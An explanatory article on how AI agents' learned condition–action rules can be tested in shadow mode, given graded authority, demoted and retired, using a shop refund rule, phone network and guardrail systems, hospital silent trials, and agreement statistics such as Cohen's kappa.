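# Testing, activating and retiring learned rules in AI systems

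## What is a learned rule and what stages does it pass through?

A learned rule is a condition and an action that an AI system derives from experience and keeps so that it can repeat the action whenever the condition holds. Most of these systems are AI agents. In an agent, a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a payment system or an email account. An agent that handles customer requests might learn when a manager grants an exception, and one on a phone might learn which network the owner prefers at the office. Such a rule saves work as long as it is right. But it can be wrong from the start, because the agent generalised from too few cases, or become wrong later, when prices, policies or people change. Developers therefore need ways to test a rule before an agent uses it and to take it out of use afterwards.

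### How an agent comes to hold a rule

By default, an agent's know-how sits in transcripts that disappear when the session ends, so the agent has to work out the same routine again the next time (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*). One remedy is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Badhe and colleagues object that the routines agents need depend on tools and company conventions, which change faster than anyone retrains a model. The other remedy is to store the lesson outside the model, as text or code.

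*PEAM* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone system that learns rules from how its owner switches networks. Whenever the owner switches by hand, the phone records the situation just before (time, place, open app, signal quality), the owner's choice, and the situation just after. While the phone is idle, such as overnight, software groups similar records. A small language model reads each group, infers the owner's likely goal, and writes rules with a condition and an action. The model then compares the groups, merges duplicates and, where two rules clash, drops conclusions that only an isolated group supports. From then on, the phone checks the current situation against the stored conditions without using the language model. Finding a rule took 0.573 milliseconds on average. The researchers fine-tuned the model once beforehand to teach it about mobile networks, but learning an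 owner's habits changes only the stored rules and a short profile that the model writes from them.

For an exact definition, Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, are more useful. Their system is a guardrail, a layer that inspects what an agent is about to do and allows or refuses it. A rule $r$ is a pair $(\phi_r, d_r)$, where $\phi_r$ is a condition and $d_r$ a decision. The scope of the rule is the set of all events that satisfy $\phi_r$. One of their rules has the condition "the data are confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation" and the decision "refuse". As cases with known correct answers come in, the system keeps two counts for each rule:

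$$s(r) = \text{cases in scope whose label equals } d_r, \qquad c(r) = \text{cases in scope whose label differs from } d_r.$$

These counts are the rule's support and contradiction. A case outside the rule's scope adds to neither. If the language model later rewrites the condition, the system discards the old counts and recounts from its archive of labelled cases.

### Learned rules, written rules and weights

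A rule written by a person can look exactly the same as a learned one. Wan and colleagues compare their system with eleven handwritten conditions, one of which calls for the cellular network when the Wi-Fi quality score is below 3 and the cellular score is at least 80. But a person who writes a rule usually has a reason and can state it, and somebody is answerable for the rule before it runs. A learned rule is supported only by the cases it came from and a model's guess about why they turned out as they did.

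The guess can be wrong. Wan and colleagues interviewed phone owners about their habits and compared the answers with the rules. The system had written three rules for one owner, including one about switching to the first SIM card when using system tools, but the owner had mentioned none of them. The rules may still be correct, since people forget their own habits, but unconfirmed rules are a poor basis for a phone to act on.

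A manager can easily read a stored rule about small refunds, count the cases for and against it, and delete it without changing anything else. This makes it practical to test and retire single rules. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead, which contain no separate line about small refunds that a manager could read, check or delete in this way.

Most of the research is about *agent skills*, a wider category that includes learned rules. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which other programs can call it. A learned rule is about the smallest such skill, a condition with a single action attached. Jiang and colleagues trace the idea to ACT-R, a theory of human cognition that is older than language models and in which know-how consists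 of condition–action pairs. Results about skills are therefore relevant to learned rules, but they don't all carry over, because a long procedure can fail in more ways than a single action.

Jiang and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 86 tasks, skills curated by people raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, while skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 percentage points. They caution that these results come from a single benchmark that has not been peer reviewed. The models also wrote their skills without trying them out. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with Voyager, a Minecraft agent that runs each new skill in the game before keeping it and benefits from its own skills.

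*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer comparison, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. A method that turned finished runs straight into skills changed three models' scores by +2.6, −4.1 and −1.0 points relative to having no library. The paper's own method first checks whether a success came from the skill, the agent's exploration or the environment, and adds only successful, reusable discoveries to the library. It raised all three scores slightly, by 2.6, 1.1 and 0.9 points.

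### Why existence and authority are separate

Authority is permission for a rule to influence or make real decisions. Storing a rule should not automatically give it authority, because the checks available when a rule is new are mostly checks of form. In the guardrail of Nguyen and colleagues, a program rejects any rule that refers to a field that doesn't exist, or that would give the opposite answer to another rule on some possible event. A rule can pass both checks and still fit only a handful of observations, or a pattern that does not last. If storing a rule also activated it, a developer with a promising but unproven rule would have to either discard it without learning whether it was good or test it on real cases. Separating storage from authority lets the rule stay in storage while its support and contradiction grow and something else makes the decisions.

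Nguyen and colleagues tested this separation by removing the evidence gate, so that every rule took effect as soon as it passed the formal checks. They measured performance by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that drops both when a system misses cases and when it raises false alarms. F1 fell by a modest 0.03, compared with 0.13 when they removed the formal checks instead. The gated system scored higher even though the test counted every event without an active rule as an error, so each good rule still waiting to be activated lowered its score. The test used recorded agent behaviour from three benchmarks, with the correct answers for half the cases revealed after each round, which is more feedback than many deployments will get.

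### The refund rule, from candidate to retirement

Later sections return to this invented example. A shop has an AI assistant, and a staff member who reads each refund request and approves or refuses it. The assistant's language model writes a rule from the record of past requests: if the request is for less than $50 and the shop delivered the order in the last 30 days, approve it. The "if" part is the condition, and "approve" is the action. The scope is every request that meets the condition, about 20 a day. It excludes a $70 request or a request for an order delivered two months ago. The staff member is the baseline, meaning the person or existing system that decides while the rule is not allowed to.

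At first the invented rule is a **candidate**. It exists only as text, and the assistant does not yet match it against live requests. A person or program checks that the order system records delivery dates and that no other rule requires a refusal in the same cases. If the rule passes, it moves to the next stage. Otherwise it is rewritten or discarded.

In the **shadow** stage, the assistant matches the rule against each live request and logs what it would have done, but the staff member decides without seeing the log. Suppose the staff member approves 19 of the 20 requests in scope one day and refuses one. Support goes up by 19 and contradiction by one. The rule leaves this stage when its evidence reaches the activation threshold, which is the amount the shop requires before it gives a rule any authority.

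With **limited authority**, the rule starts to affect decisions, but only within set limits. The assistant might show "approve" as a suggestion that the staff member has to confirm, or it might approve on its own only when the sum is below $20. The rule is extended to the rest of its scope if the results are good and returned to shadow if they are bad.

Once the rule is **active**, the assistant approves every request in scope without asking anyone. The rule stays active only as long as new cases keep supporting it. Older cases should count for less over time because they become less relevant to present conditions.

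Now suppose some customers discover that they can order cheap goods and claim refunds without returning them. The staff member notices this while checking a sample of requests and starts refusing them. The shop then changes the rule's status to **demoted**. The assistant stops approving these requests and the staff member handles them again, but the shop keeps the counts on file so that it can restore the rule if later cases support it.

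The last stage is **retired**. When the shop shortens its refund window to 14 days, the rule's old condition no longer matches any policy, so the shop removes the rule from use. A rule for the 14-day window would start as a new candidate. A rule that performs badly in shadow can also move straight to retired without ever having acted.

Published systems have parts of this sequence under other names. *PEAM*'s rules are silent, active or invalid. *From Memory to Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that condenses its memories into reusable skills, has probationary, active and archived ones. The fit with the six stages is rough:

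| Stage | Wan and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | *From Memory to Skills* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | no separate stage | proposed, before the formal checks | no separate stage |
| Shadow | silent: the phone watches what the owner chooses | verified but not active | no separate stage |
| Limited authority | active: the phone proposes, the owner must accept | no separate stage | probationary: in use, on trial |
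| Active | no separate stage | active: the rule decides | active |
| Demoted | back to silent | back to verified only | no separate stage |
| Retired | invalid, permanently | deleted in a later update | archived, no longer retrieved by default |

In the phone system, a new rule must match the owner's own choice twice in a row before it becomes active. A demoted rule returns as soon as its confidence score recovers, without repeating that trial, because the system has kept the information it already had about the rule. An invalid rule never returns, which is why demotion and retirement should have separate names.

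### Two errors and who bears them

When deciding how easily rules should move forward, a developer with a given amount of evidence can reduce the risk of acting on a bad rule only by increasing the risk of withholding a good one, and vice versa.

In the invented shop, a bad approval rule would lose just under $1,000 a day if all 20 daily approvals were wrong. The loss would also be hard to notice, since customers seldom complain about refunds they shouldn't have received. A bad rule for refusing refunds would harm customers instead, and the shop would hear about it quickly. If the shop withholds a good rule, the staff member keeps reading 20 easy requests a day and customers keep waiting longer for their money, as they did before the rule existed. Because withholding a rule only continues existing problems, there seems to me a decent argument for leaning towards caution wherever the baseline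 works tolerably well.

The argument is weaker where the baseline is poor. If a guardrail withholds a sound rule against sending confidential files outside the company, the files may be sent, and the delay can harm the people whose data they contain. Nguyen and colleagues therefore let a developer set the required evidence separately for rules that allow and rules that refuse. They suggest requiring more evidence for rules that allow where wrongly allowing an action does more harm than wrongly refusing it, though they used the same settings for both in their own experiments. The phone case is simpler because the owner is affected either way, by a wrong switch when a bad rule is active and by having to tap manually when a good rule is inactive.

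### What the surveys of agent skills leave thin

Researchers now usually organise work on agent skills by lifecycle stage, but they disagree on the number of stages. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) reports a division into acquisition, retrieval or selection, and evolution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) has four stages, Jiang and colleagues have seven, and Badhe and colleagues have nine. All of them cover how a skill is acquired and how an agent finds it again, but none has a separate stage in which a skill runs on live cases without affecting them. Jiang and colleagues include retirement in a last stage called evaluation and update. Badhe and colleagues mention "eventual decommissioning" when they introduce the lifecycle but do not give it a stage.

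Of the 19 existing systems that Jiang and colleagues map, 17 have execution as a primary focus, 9 have evaluation and 7 have discovery, so evaluation is not the only neglected stage. Badhe and colleagues list a different set of 19 systems, 17 of which check a skill in some way before storing it. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) nevertheless calls the lack of robust evaluation frameworks a critical bottleneck and warns that one outdated skill can spread errors through later tasks.

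Most of the systems that Badhe and colleagues list use unit tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with a known correct answer. Several others use a second language model as a judge. A unit test works well for a skill that sorts a spreadsheet. For the invented refund rule, it could confirm that the assistant reads the amount and the delivery date correctly, but not that approving the refund is right. The closest thing to a correct answer on that question is the staff member's decision on each request.

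## How does a rule run in shadow mode?

In shadow mode, the system logs the rule's proposal for each live case next to the decision the baseline makes without seeing it, so that someone can compare the two later.

The practice is older than AI agents. Tesla told California's motor vehicle department that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing autonomous technology in "shadow mode" during normal driving (Evans, 2018, *Tesla letter reveals how customer-owned cars test AV tech in shadow mode*). One use was emergency braking. The car's computer would compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, according to a Tesla statement in ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers*. Medical researchers have other names for the same practice, including "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and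 colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*).

A developer could instead replay a rule on old records, which is quicker and cheaper. But old records have usually been sorted and cleaned, and they come from the conditions in which the system learned the rule. Live cases include missing fields, new formats and new kinds of customer. A rule can therefore do well on old records and badly on live cases, as happened with an AI model for kidney scans at a Toronto hospital (described below).

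### One refund request, step by step

The shop freezes the rule's version before the first case so that nobody edits the rule during the test. If the assistant's language model rewords "less than $50" as "$50 or less", that creates a new version, and the shop has to keep its results separate from the old version's. The version should also cover the program that reads the amount and the delivery date, and any language model needed to interpret the condition (say, "the customer reports damage"), because changing either can change a result.

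Suppose a customer asks for a $32 refund on an order delivered 11 days ago. Before the staff member opens the request, the assistant saves these values, finds that the request meets the condition, and writes "approve" in the log with the time. If it ran the rule at the end of the day instead, the order record might already contain traces of the decision, such as a changed status or a note, and the assistant could base its proposal on them. The early timestamp also prevents anyone from changing the proposal unnoticed once the decision is known.

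The staff member then decides without seeing the log, a practice researchers call blinding. If the screen showed "approve", a busy person might go along with it, and the log would record an agreement that the proposal had caused. Hiding the word wouldn't be enough if the assistant moved the requests it would approve to the top of the queue, because the staff member would soon work out what the order meant.

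Some weeks later, the shop adds the outcome, which is how the person's decision turned out, for instance whether the customer sent the goods back or a manager reversed the refund. Whoever fills in the outcome should also not see the proposal, at least where the outcome is a matter of judgement.

The assistant should also log requests outside the rule's scope, if only briefly. Suppose a $32 request fails the condition because its delivery date is missing. Without a log entry, nobody would notice that the rule was skipping cases it should have covered.

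### What goes into a log entry

For the invented refund rule, a full entry would look something like this:

| Field | Invented entry | What the shop can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 4471 | Which proposal, decision and outcome belong together; whether a request counts twice |
| Times of arrival and proposal | 10:02:11 and 10:02:12 | Whether the proposal came before the decision; whether results change from week to week |
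| Versions of the rule and of the software that reads orders | rule 1, reader 3.2 | Which cases are evidence for the current rule |
| Input values as read | $32, 11 days | Whether the assistant read the order correctly; what a reworded rule would have proposed |
| Scope result | in scope | How often the rule fires; whether missing data keep cases out |
| Proposal, with its score if there is one | approve, no score | Agreement with the baseline; the effect of a different cut-off |
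| Run status | complete | Whether a gap in the log is a failure or a case out of scope |
| Other rules that matched | none | Whether this rule would have changed the result |
| Baseline's decision, time and person | approve, 10:40, staff member A | Support and contradiction; whether the disagreements all come from one person |
| Reason, if the person gave one | none | Why a contradiction happened |
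| What the person could see | no proposal | Whether the decision was blind |
| Outcome and its date | goods returned after 19 days | Whether the decision turned out well; how many outcomes are still missing |

From these entries the shop can calculate the rule's counterfactual agreement, which is the share of cases in scope where the logged proposal matches the baseline's decision. On the invented day with 19 approvals and one refusal, it is 19 out of 20, or 95%. This agreement doesn't prove that the rule is correct, since the staff member can be wrong too. If a customer withdraws a request before anyone decides, there is no decision to compare, so the shop should exclude the case but report how many such cases there were.

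### PEAM: a phone that watches before it proposes

PEAM, the system that learns phone network settings, puts every new rule through a shadow stage, described in the appendix of the paper by Wan and colleagues. A new rule starts out silent, however confident the language model was when writing it. When a silent rule's condition holds, the phone shows its owner nothing and records which network the owner picks. The rule becomes active once the owner's picks match it twice in a row, and any mismatch resets the count. If the picks go match, mismatch, match, match, the rule becomes active at the fourth.

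Each rule $r$ also has a confidence score $q_r$, which moves by fixed steps:

$$q_r \leftarrow \begin{cases} q_r + \Delta^+ & \text{if the owner's choice agrees with the rule,} \\ q_r - \Delta^- & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Two thresholds on this score decide when an active rule goes back to silent and when a rule becomes invalid for good.

Once a rule is active, the phone shows the owner the proposed setting and asks whether to accept it, so the owner now chooses after seeing the suggestion. The owner may accept because they would have chosen that setting anyway, or only because it looked harmless. A refusal or a lack of response lowers the rule's score, so a sound rule could return to silent mode because the owner was too busy to answer.

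The paper is inconsistent about whether the phone needs the owner's permission to apply an active rule. According to the appendix, the phone changes the setting only after the owner explicitly accepts, and the main text's section on how the system stores its rules agrees that the phone asks first. But the section on real-time execution has no such step. There, the phone finds the best matching rule and applies its action. In the description of a demonstration on a real phone, the system also applies a learned strategy automatically.

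Whether the phone asks before switching or switches by itself affects the evidence as well as the owner's control. If it asks, every use of an active rule produces an answer to score. If it switches by itself, the owner can disagree only by switching back, and the scoring scheme for active rules covers acceptance, refusal and silence but not switching back.

Wan and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, such as the step that compares groups of records, but they never removed the two-match requirement. There is therefore no experimental evidence that two matches are enough, or that waiting for them works better than activating a rule immediately.

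Their test on real owners replayed about two months of records from 82 people. They wrote rules from the earlier part and compared those rules with what the owners did in the later part. When a rule fired, its action was right 72.34% of the time. Only 25.86% of the later records triggered any rule, and 39 of the 63 rules never fired. In live use, those 39 would presumably never have fired either, leaving no evidence for or against them.

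### Log-only policies in Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, now has a setting for shadow mode. A gateway receives each request an agent makes to use a tool, and a policy engine decides whether to allow it. The engine allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Developers write these policies themselves, but the setting would work equally well for a learned rule in the same format.

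*Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a mode setting for each policy and a similar one for the whole engine. An active policy counts towards the decision. The engine also checks log-only policies against every request, but it reports their results separately and they never affect the decision. If a developer sets the engine itself to log-only, the gateway enforces nothing, not even the active policies. Developers can use the policy setting to try a new policy alongside those already in force, and the engine setting to watch a whole set of policies before enforcing any.

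The two main counts the system keeps for a log-only policy are the number of requests it matched and the number of "decision flips", meaning requests on which the final decision would have been different if the policy had been active. Suppose a log-only policy forbids refunds above $100 and matches 40 requests. If the active policies already refused 37 of them, and enforcing the new policy would have changed the decision on the other three, the system counts three flips.

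AWS treats flips as the main sign of whether a policy is ready, because a long run of zero flips means that enforcing it would not block current traffic. But a policy that never matches anything also has zero flips, so a developer needs to check both matches and flips. A policy written to stop something harmful should flip some decisions. The baseline is the set of active policies rather than a person, so a flip shows only that the new policy and the active ones differ. Someone still has to read the flipped requests and judge which side was right.

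AWS offers a way to run a policy in shadow mode when the policy acts on a score, such as one that blocks violent content when a classifier is more than 70% confident. The developer collects scores over days or weeks of real traffic. If the developer has a set of requests already labelled harmless or malicious, they can calculate how each possible cut-off would have performed. If not, AWS suggests reading samples with high, low and ambiguous middle scores.

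In AWS's worked example, the policy runs in log-only mode with a cut-off of 0.7, and the developer then activates it with a cut-off of 0.65, so the version that goes live is not the one that ran in shadow. This does little harm if the log has a score for every request, because the developer can calculate what a cut-off of 0.65 would have done. It is unclear whether the log has them all, because the instructions describe scores for every request, but the list of metrics describes scores only for requests that the policy matched. In that case, the log would have no scores between 0.65 and 0.7.

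Log-only checks can also fail partway through. The gateway still returns the correct decision, but the log may be missing entries. A separate count tracks incomplete checks, so developers can set an alarm on it. A developer who ignored that count could mistake a failed check for one with no violations. Developers can also return an active policy that causes trouble to log-only under the same name, and the engine keeps recording what it would have done.

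### Silent trials in hospitals

Medicine has better evidence of what shadow mode can catch. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases resolve by themselves, but some infants have an obstruction and need surgery. To find out which, doctors repeat ultrasounds every few months, often for years, and sometimes add invasive tests. The model was meant to predict the need for surgery from the first ultrasound images.

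The researchers measured it by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. They had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients and held back a random fifth for testing. The AUC on that fifth was 0.90.

From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model on new patients. A separate research team recorded its predictions while the clinicians, who didn't see them, treated the infants as usual. The team later added whether the clinicians had decided to operate. On 523 new scans, the AUC was 0.50. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen in advance, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. In a live launch, the clinicians would have received a warning about every infant, but in shadow mode the failure affected nobody's care.

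Kwong and colleagues found three differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61), a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images were PNG files, only some of them processed, instead of processed JPEG files. The detailed results suggest that the image files caused almost all of the model's poor performance, although the paper's abstract lists all three differences as issues that the team corrected. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only from 0.50 to 0.51. Converting the new images to JPEG as well raised it to 0.85, and converting them without adding age or side raised it to 0.84.

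The 0.85 was not an independent test result, because the researchers had used these patients to find the repair. They retrained the model on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, or 0.92 from images alone, but these figures overstate the recovery. At the chosen cut-off, the model caught at least 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but also flagged nearly half of those that didn't, compared with about 31% in the original laboratory test. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that whether a child had surgery also depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, so it is an imperfect standard for judging the model's predictions.

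No test on the original images could have revealed the problem, because they had all gone through the same processing. The refund rule could fail in the same way if the shop's order system switched its dates from day/month to month/day. The assistant would get the wrong number of days even though the rule's wording hadn't changed. With the input values in the log, the shop could trace a sudden run of disagreements to the dates fairly quickly.

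The Toronto team also recorded additional fields, namely each patient's sex and postal code, the affected side and the make of the ultrasound machine, so it could check whether the final model failed for any group. The model caught at least 95% of the surgical cases in every group that had any, but its false alarm rate varied between groups.

Shadow mode can also help people choose settings before launch. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), Bramley, Sharman and colleagues ran a commercial system in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The system looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the reporting queue. In June and July 2024, it analysed 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by family doctors, and staff did not see its output.

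The researchers compared how often each abnormality appeared in these X-rays and in 1,282 older ones from patients with confirmed lung cancer. Prioritising 18 abnormalities would have caught 90.80% of the known cancers and moved up 10.80% of the ordinary X-rays. Prioritising 41 would have caught 97.27% and moved up 37.92%. A group of clinicians chose 32, which would have caught 95.87% and moved up 21.64%.

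The shadow run showed how much work each choice would create, but not how many cancers the system would find, because Bramley and colleagues never established which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. They assumed 1% did, based on earlier studies. The figures for cancers caught come from the older X-rays, which included only patients whose radiologist had already reported an abnormality, so the study can't show whether the system would have found a cancer that people missed. Some of the researchers work for the companies that supply the system and the platform it runs on. None of this makes the workload figures less useful, but the claim that the approach is safe depends on the older X-rays and the assumed 1% prevalence, not on outcomes from the shadow run.

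This gap seems to be common. The preprint *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025, identified 891 articles and included 75. Most reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against what was true of the patients in that clinic, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. *Nature Health* has since published the review. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that there are still no formal guidelines for running a silent trial. Some of the same researchers are now working on them. Until they exist, the phrase "tested in a silent trial" is weak evidence that anyone recorded the outcomes.

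### What shadow mode costs

When a shop runs a rule in shadow mode, a staff member still reads all 20 requests a day. The assistant makes its own decisions as well, but the shop uses only the staff member's. Checking a condition as simple as an amount and a date takes almost no extra computing, but having a language model read each request takes more. Shadow mode can also slow the agent slightly. AgentCore's gateway checks log-only policies before it returns its response, so a slow check could delay the agent even though it can't change the answer.

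People are often the larger expense. The Toronto trial needed data storage, a second team to record predictions, and staff who knew enough about AI to diagnose the failure. Kwong and colleagues advise hospitals to find a clinician who can champion the project and secure funding. A shop can automate most of the logging, but somebody still has to review the disagreements.

Shadow mode also causes a delay, which depends on how often the rule fires and how long outcomes take. The invented refund rule would have 100 cases after five days, but if customers have 30 days to return goods, the shop would wait about five weeks for the last outcome. A rule that fires once a month would have only 12 cases after a year, so shadow mode may never produce enough evidence for it. For the chest X-rays, two months was long enough to count abnormalities but too short to learn which patients had cancer, so the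 researchers used older cases.

Finally, the log is a second copy of people's data, and somebody has to keep it long enough to add the outcomes. Phone data can be intimate. The records that Wan and colleagues collected include the time, the place, the app on the screen and the name of the Wi-Fi network. Their design keeps the records on the owner's phone, although the study's participants agreed to upload theirs in encrypted form. The Toronto program also saved its output locally and sent nothing over the internet.

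In Manchester, the researchers anonymised the data before analysing them. This protects patients well, but it can make a later check impossible, because researchers can't match a diagnosis that arrives six months later to the original record. A compromise is to number each case and store the list linking numbers to people separately, with a date for deleting it. The shop could do this and store the amount and the days since delivery without the customer's name or address.

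The log should include more than the fields that the current rule uses. A recount after a change of condition, like the one in the guardrail of Nguyen and colleagues, works only if the archive has the fields that the new condition uses. For example, if the shop later suspects that its rule goes wrong for electronics, it can check the old cases only if the log includes the product type.

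## What does agreement with human decisions show?

Counterfactual agreement shows how often a rule and the baseline would have made the same decision, not how often either was right. Let $S$ be the set of logged cases in the scope of a rule $r$ on which the baseline made a decision. Write $b_i$ for the baseline's decision on case $i$ and $d_r$ for the rule's. The agreement is then

$$A(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}[b_i = d_r] = \frac{s(r)}{s(r)+c(r)}.$$

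The term in the sum equals 1 when the two decisions match and 0 when they differ. The right side contains the rule's support and contradiction, with the baseline's decisions as the labels.

Some decisions fit neither answer, such as a refund of half the price. In its 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, the US medical regulator, the FDA, advises against discarding results that are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, because this is likely to bias the figures. One option it suggests is to calculate everything twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative.

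### The 1,000-request log

Suppose the invented shop logs 1,000 refund requests over ten days, and 200 of them meet the rule's condition. The staff's decisions look like this:

| Requests | Number | Approved | Refused | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| Out of scope | 800 | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 910 | 90 | 91% |

The rule agrees with the staff on 95% of the log. But the staff approve most requests, so a rule that approves everything would have agreed with them on 91%. *Automatic Detection of Microsleep Episodes With Deep Learning* gives a similar example from sleep research. If 90% of a recording is wakefulness, a program that labels all of it "wake" is 90% accurate but useless.

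To find what the condition contributes, the shop should compare the requests that meet the condition with the rest. Staff approved 95% of the requests that meet it, compared with 90% of the others and 91% of the whole log. The rule's 200 requests include 10 refusals, while a random 200 would include about 18. The condition does select safer requests, but most of the 95% reflects how often staff approve requests in general.

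The shop can check each part of the condition in the same way. Suppose there were 300 requests under $50, regardless of delivery date, and the staff approved 285 of them. That is also 95%, so dropping the 30-day limit would not lower agreement, and the rule would cover 100 more requests. The shop might still keep the limit because its refund policy requires one.

A rule can also get a high score by applying only to easy cases, so agreement should come with a figure for coverage. When Wan and colleagues tested phone rules on real owners, the rules written by Qwen3.5-Flash, a general-purpose language model, chose the right action 74.99% of the time they fired, compared with 72.34% for the rules from their own system. But the Qwen rules fired on only 12.49% of the later records, less than half as many as the other system's rules, so it isn't obvious which set an owner should prefer.

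Agreement also depends on how consistently the owners behave. On simulated phone owners, the same system's rules were right 99.13% of the time. Wan and colleagues generated these records from templates that each paired a condition with an action, so the simulated owners already followed rules. Real owners are less regular, and their records cover only the moments when they switched networks. A rule that would have fired when the owner was happy to leave the phone alone was therefore not counted as wrong, so the 72.34% for real owners may be too high.

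### Why kappa is zero for this rule

Two people who each approved 90% of requests at random would agree on 82% of them without reading any ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters assigned labels independently of each other, each at their observed rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

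Within its scope, the refund rule approves 100% of requests and the staff approve 95%. The expected agreement is therefore

$$p_e = 1 \times 0.95 + 0 \times 0.05 = 0.95 = p_o,$$

and kappa is zero. It would also be zero if the staff had approved 60% or 99%, because a rater who always gives the same answer agrees with anyone exactly as often as chance predicts. If the staff had approved all 200, the formula would divide zero by zero. In that case kappa is undefined, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. A kappa of zero is thus no evidence against the rule, since any rule with a single answer would get it.

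The rule leaves requests outside its scope to the staff. If we counted those requests as refusals by the rule and used the whole log, agreement would be 27% and kappa about 0.02, but these figures would describe a different rule.

Kappa can mislead even when a rule gives both answers, if one answer is rare. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give the example of two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%. Because nearly all their answers were "yes", the agreement expected by chance was 86%, and kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

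Other chance corrections can give very different results. In *AStockArena* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that make financial decisions, two sets of annotations matched on 94.43% of 1,293 items. Kappa was 0.483, but Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.938. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains why critics consider kappa too harsh in such cases. Two raters may give most items the same label because they correctly recognise that most items deserve it, and kappa treats this like guessing.

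The FDA recommends reporting agreement separately for each answer the baseline gave. It describes two tests that each agree with an existing method on 96.5% of 572 people, but one matches 97.6% of the existing method's positive results and the other only 67.8%. The refund rule matches all 190 approvals in its scope and none of the ten refusals. Any rule that can only approve will do the same, so comparing approval rates inside and outside the rule's scope is still more informative.

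Knowing how often the staff agree with each other would also help. The two eye specialists had similar expertise and still disagreed on 12% of the left eyes. If two staff members independently decided the same 100 requests and agreed on 94, a rule with 95% agreement would be about as close to the staff as they are to one another. Without the staff's own agreement rate, nobody can tell whether the remaining 5% comes from errors in the rule or ordinary variation between people.

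### Sorting the ten disagreements

The next step is to read the ten refused requests in scope. In the invented shop, a manager compares each one with the written refund policy and with what happened afterwards. The shop mixes these requests with cases where the two sides agreed, because a manager who knew that all ten were disagreements would also know what each side had decided.

The manager concludes that the staff made a mistake in four cases, for instance by misreading a delivery date. The other six are real exceptions, and most involve personalised goods, which the policy excludes from refunds. The shop can therefore add "not personalised" to the condition and start counting evidence for the new version.

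Counting the four staff mistakes in the rule's favour would give 194 out of 200, or 97%, but the FDA rejects this practice, which it calls discrepant resolution. A reviewer who looks only at disagreements can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the figure can only go up. Tossing a coin for each of the ten disagreements would favour the rule about five times and give about 97.5%, which is higher than the result of the manager's careful review.

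In the FDA's worked example, a new test and an existing method agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. After someone resolves the nine disagreements and revises the table, the apparent agreement rises to 99.5%. The new test's true accuracy, calculated from the same example, is 96.4%.

### Errors that agreement hides

The revised figure in that example is too high because the test and the existing method were both wrong on seven of the 211 people they agreed about. A learned rule is especially likely to share errors with the staff, because the agent derived it from their earlier decisions. If the staff never check whether a customer has already had a refund for an order, the rule won't check either, and each double refund will count as support for the rule.

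The counts in Nguyen and colleagues' guardrail have the same weakness. A wrong label counts as evidence for a bad rule or against a good one. They report that their system kept its advantage over other guardrails when some of the feedback was corrupted. But a habit shared by the whole staff is harder to deal with than scattered mistakes, because it skews the counts in the same direction every time.

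To find shared errors, somebody has to check agreed cases as well. One design the FDA describes is to check every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements. Suppose the manager audits 50 of the 190 agreed requests and finds two that both the rule and the staff should have refused. If the other agreed requests are similar, the estimates are

$$190 \times \frac{2}{50} = 7.6 \text{ shared errors}, \qquad \frac{6 + 7.6}{200} = 6.8\% \text{ of the rule's decisions wrong.}$$

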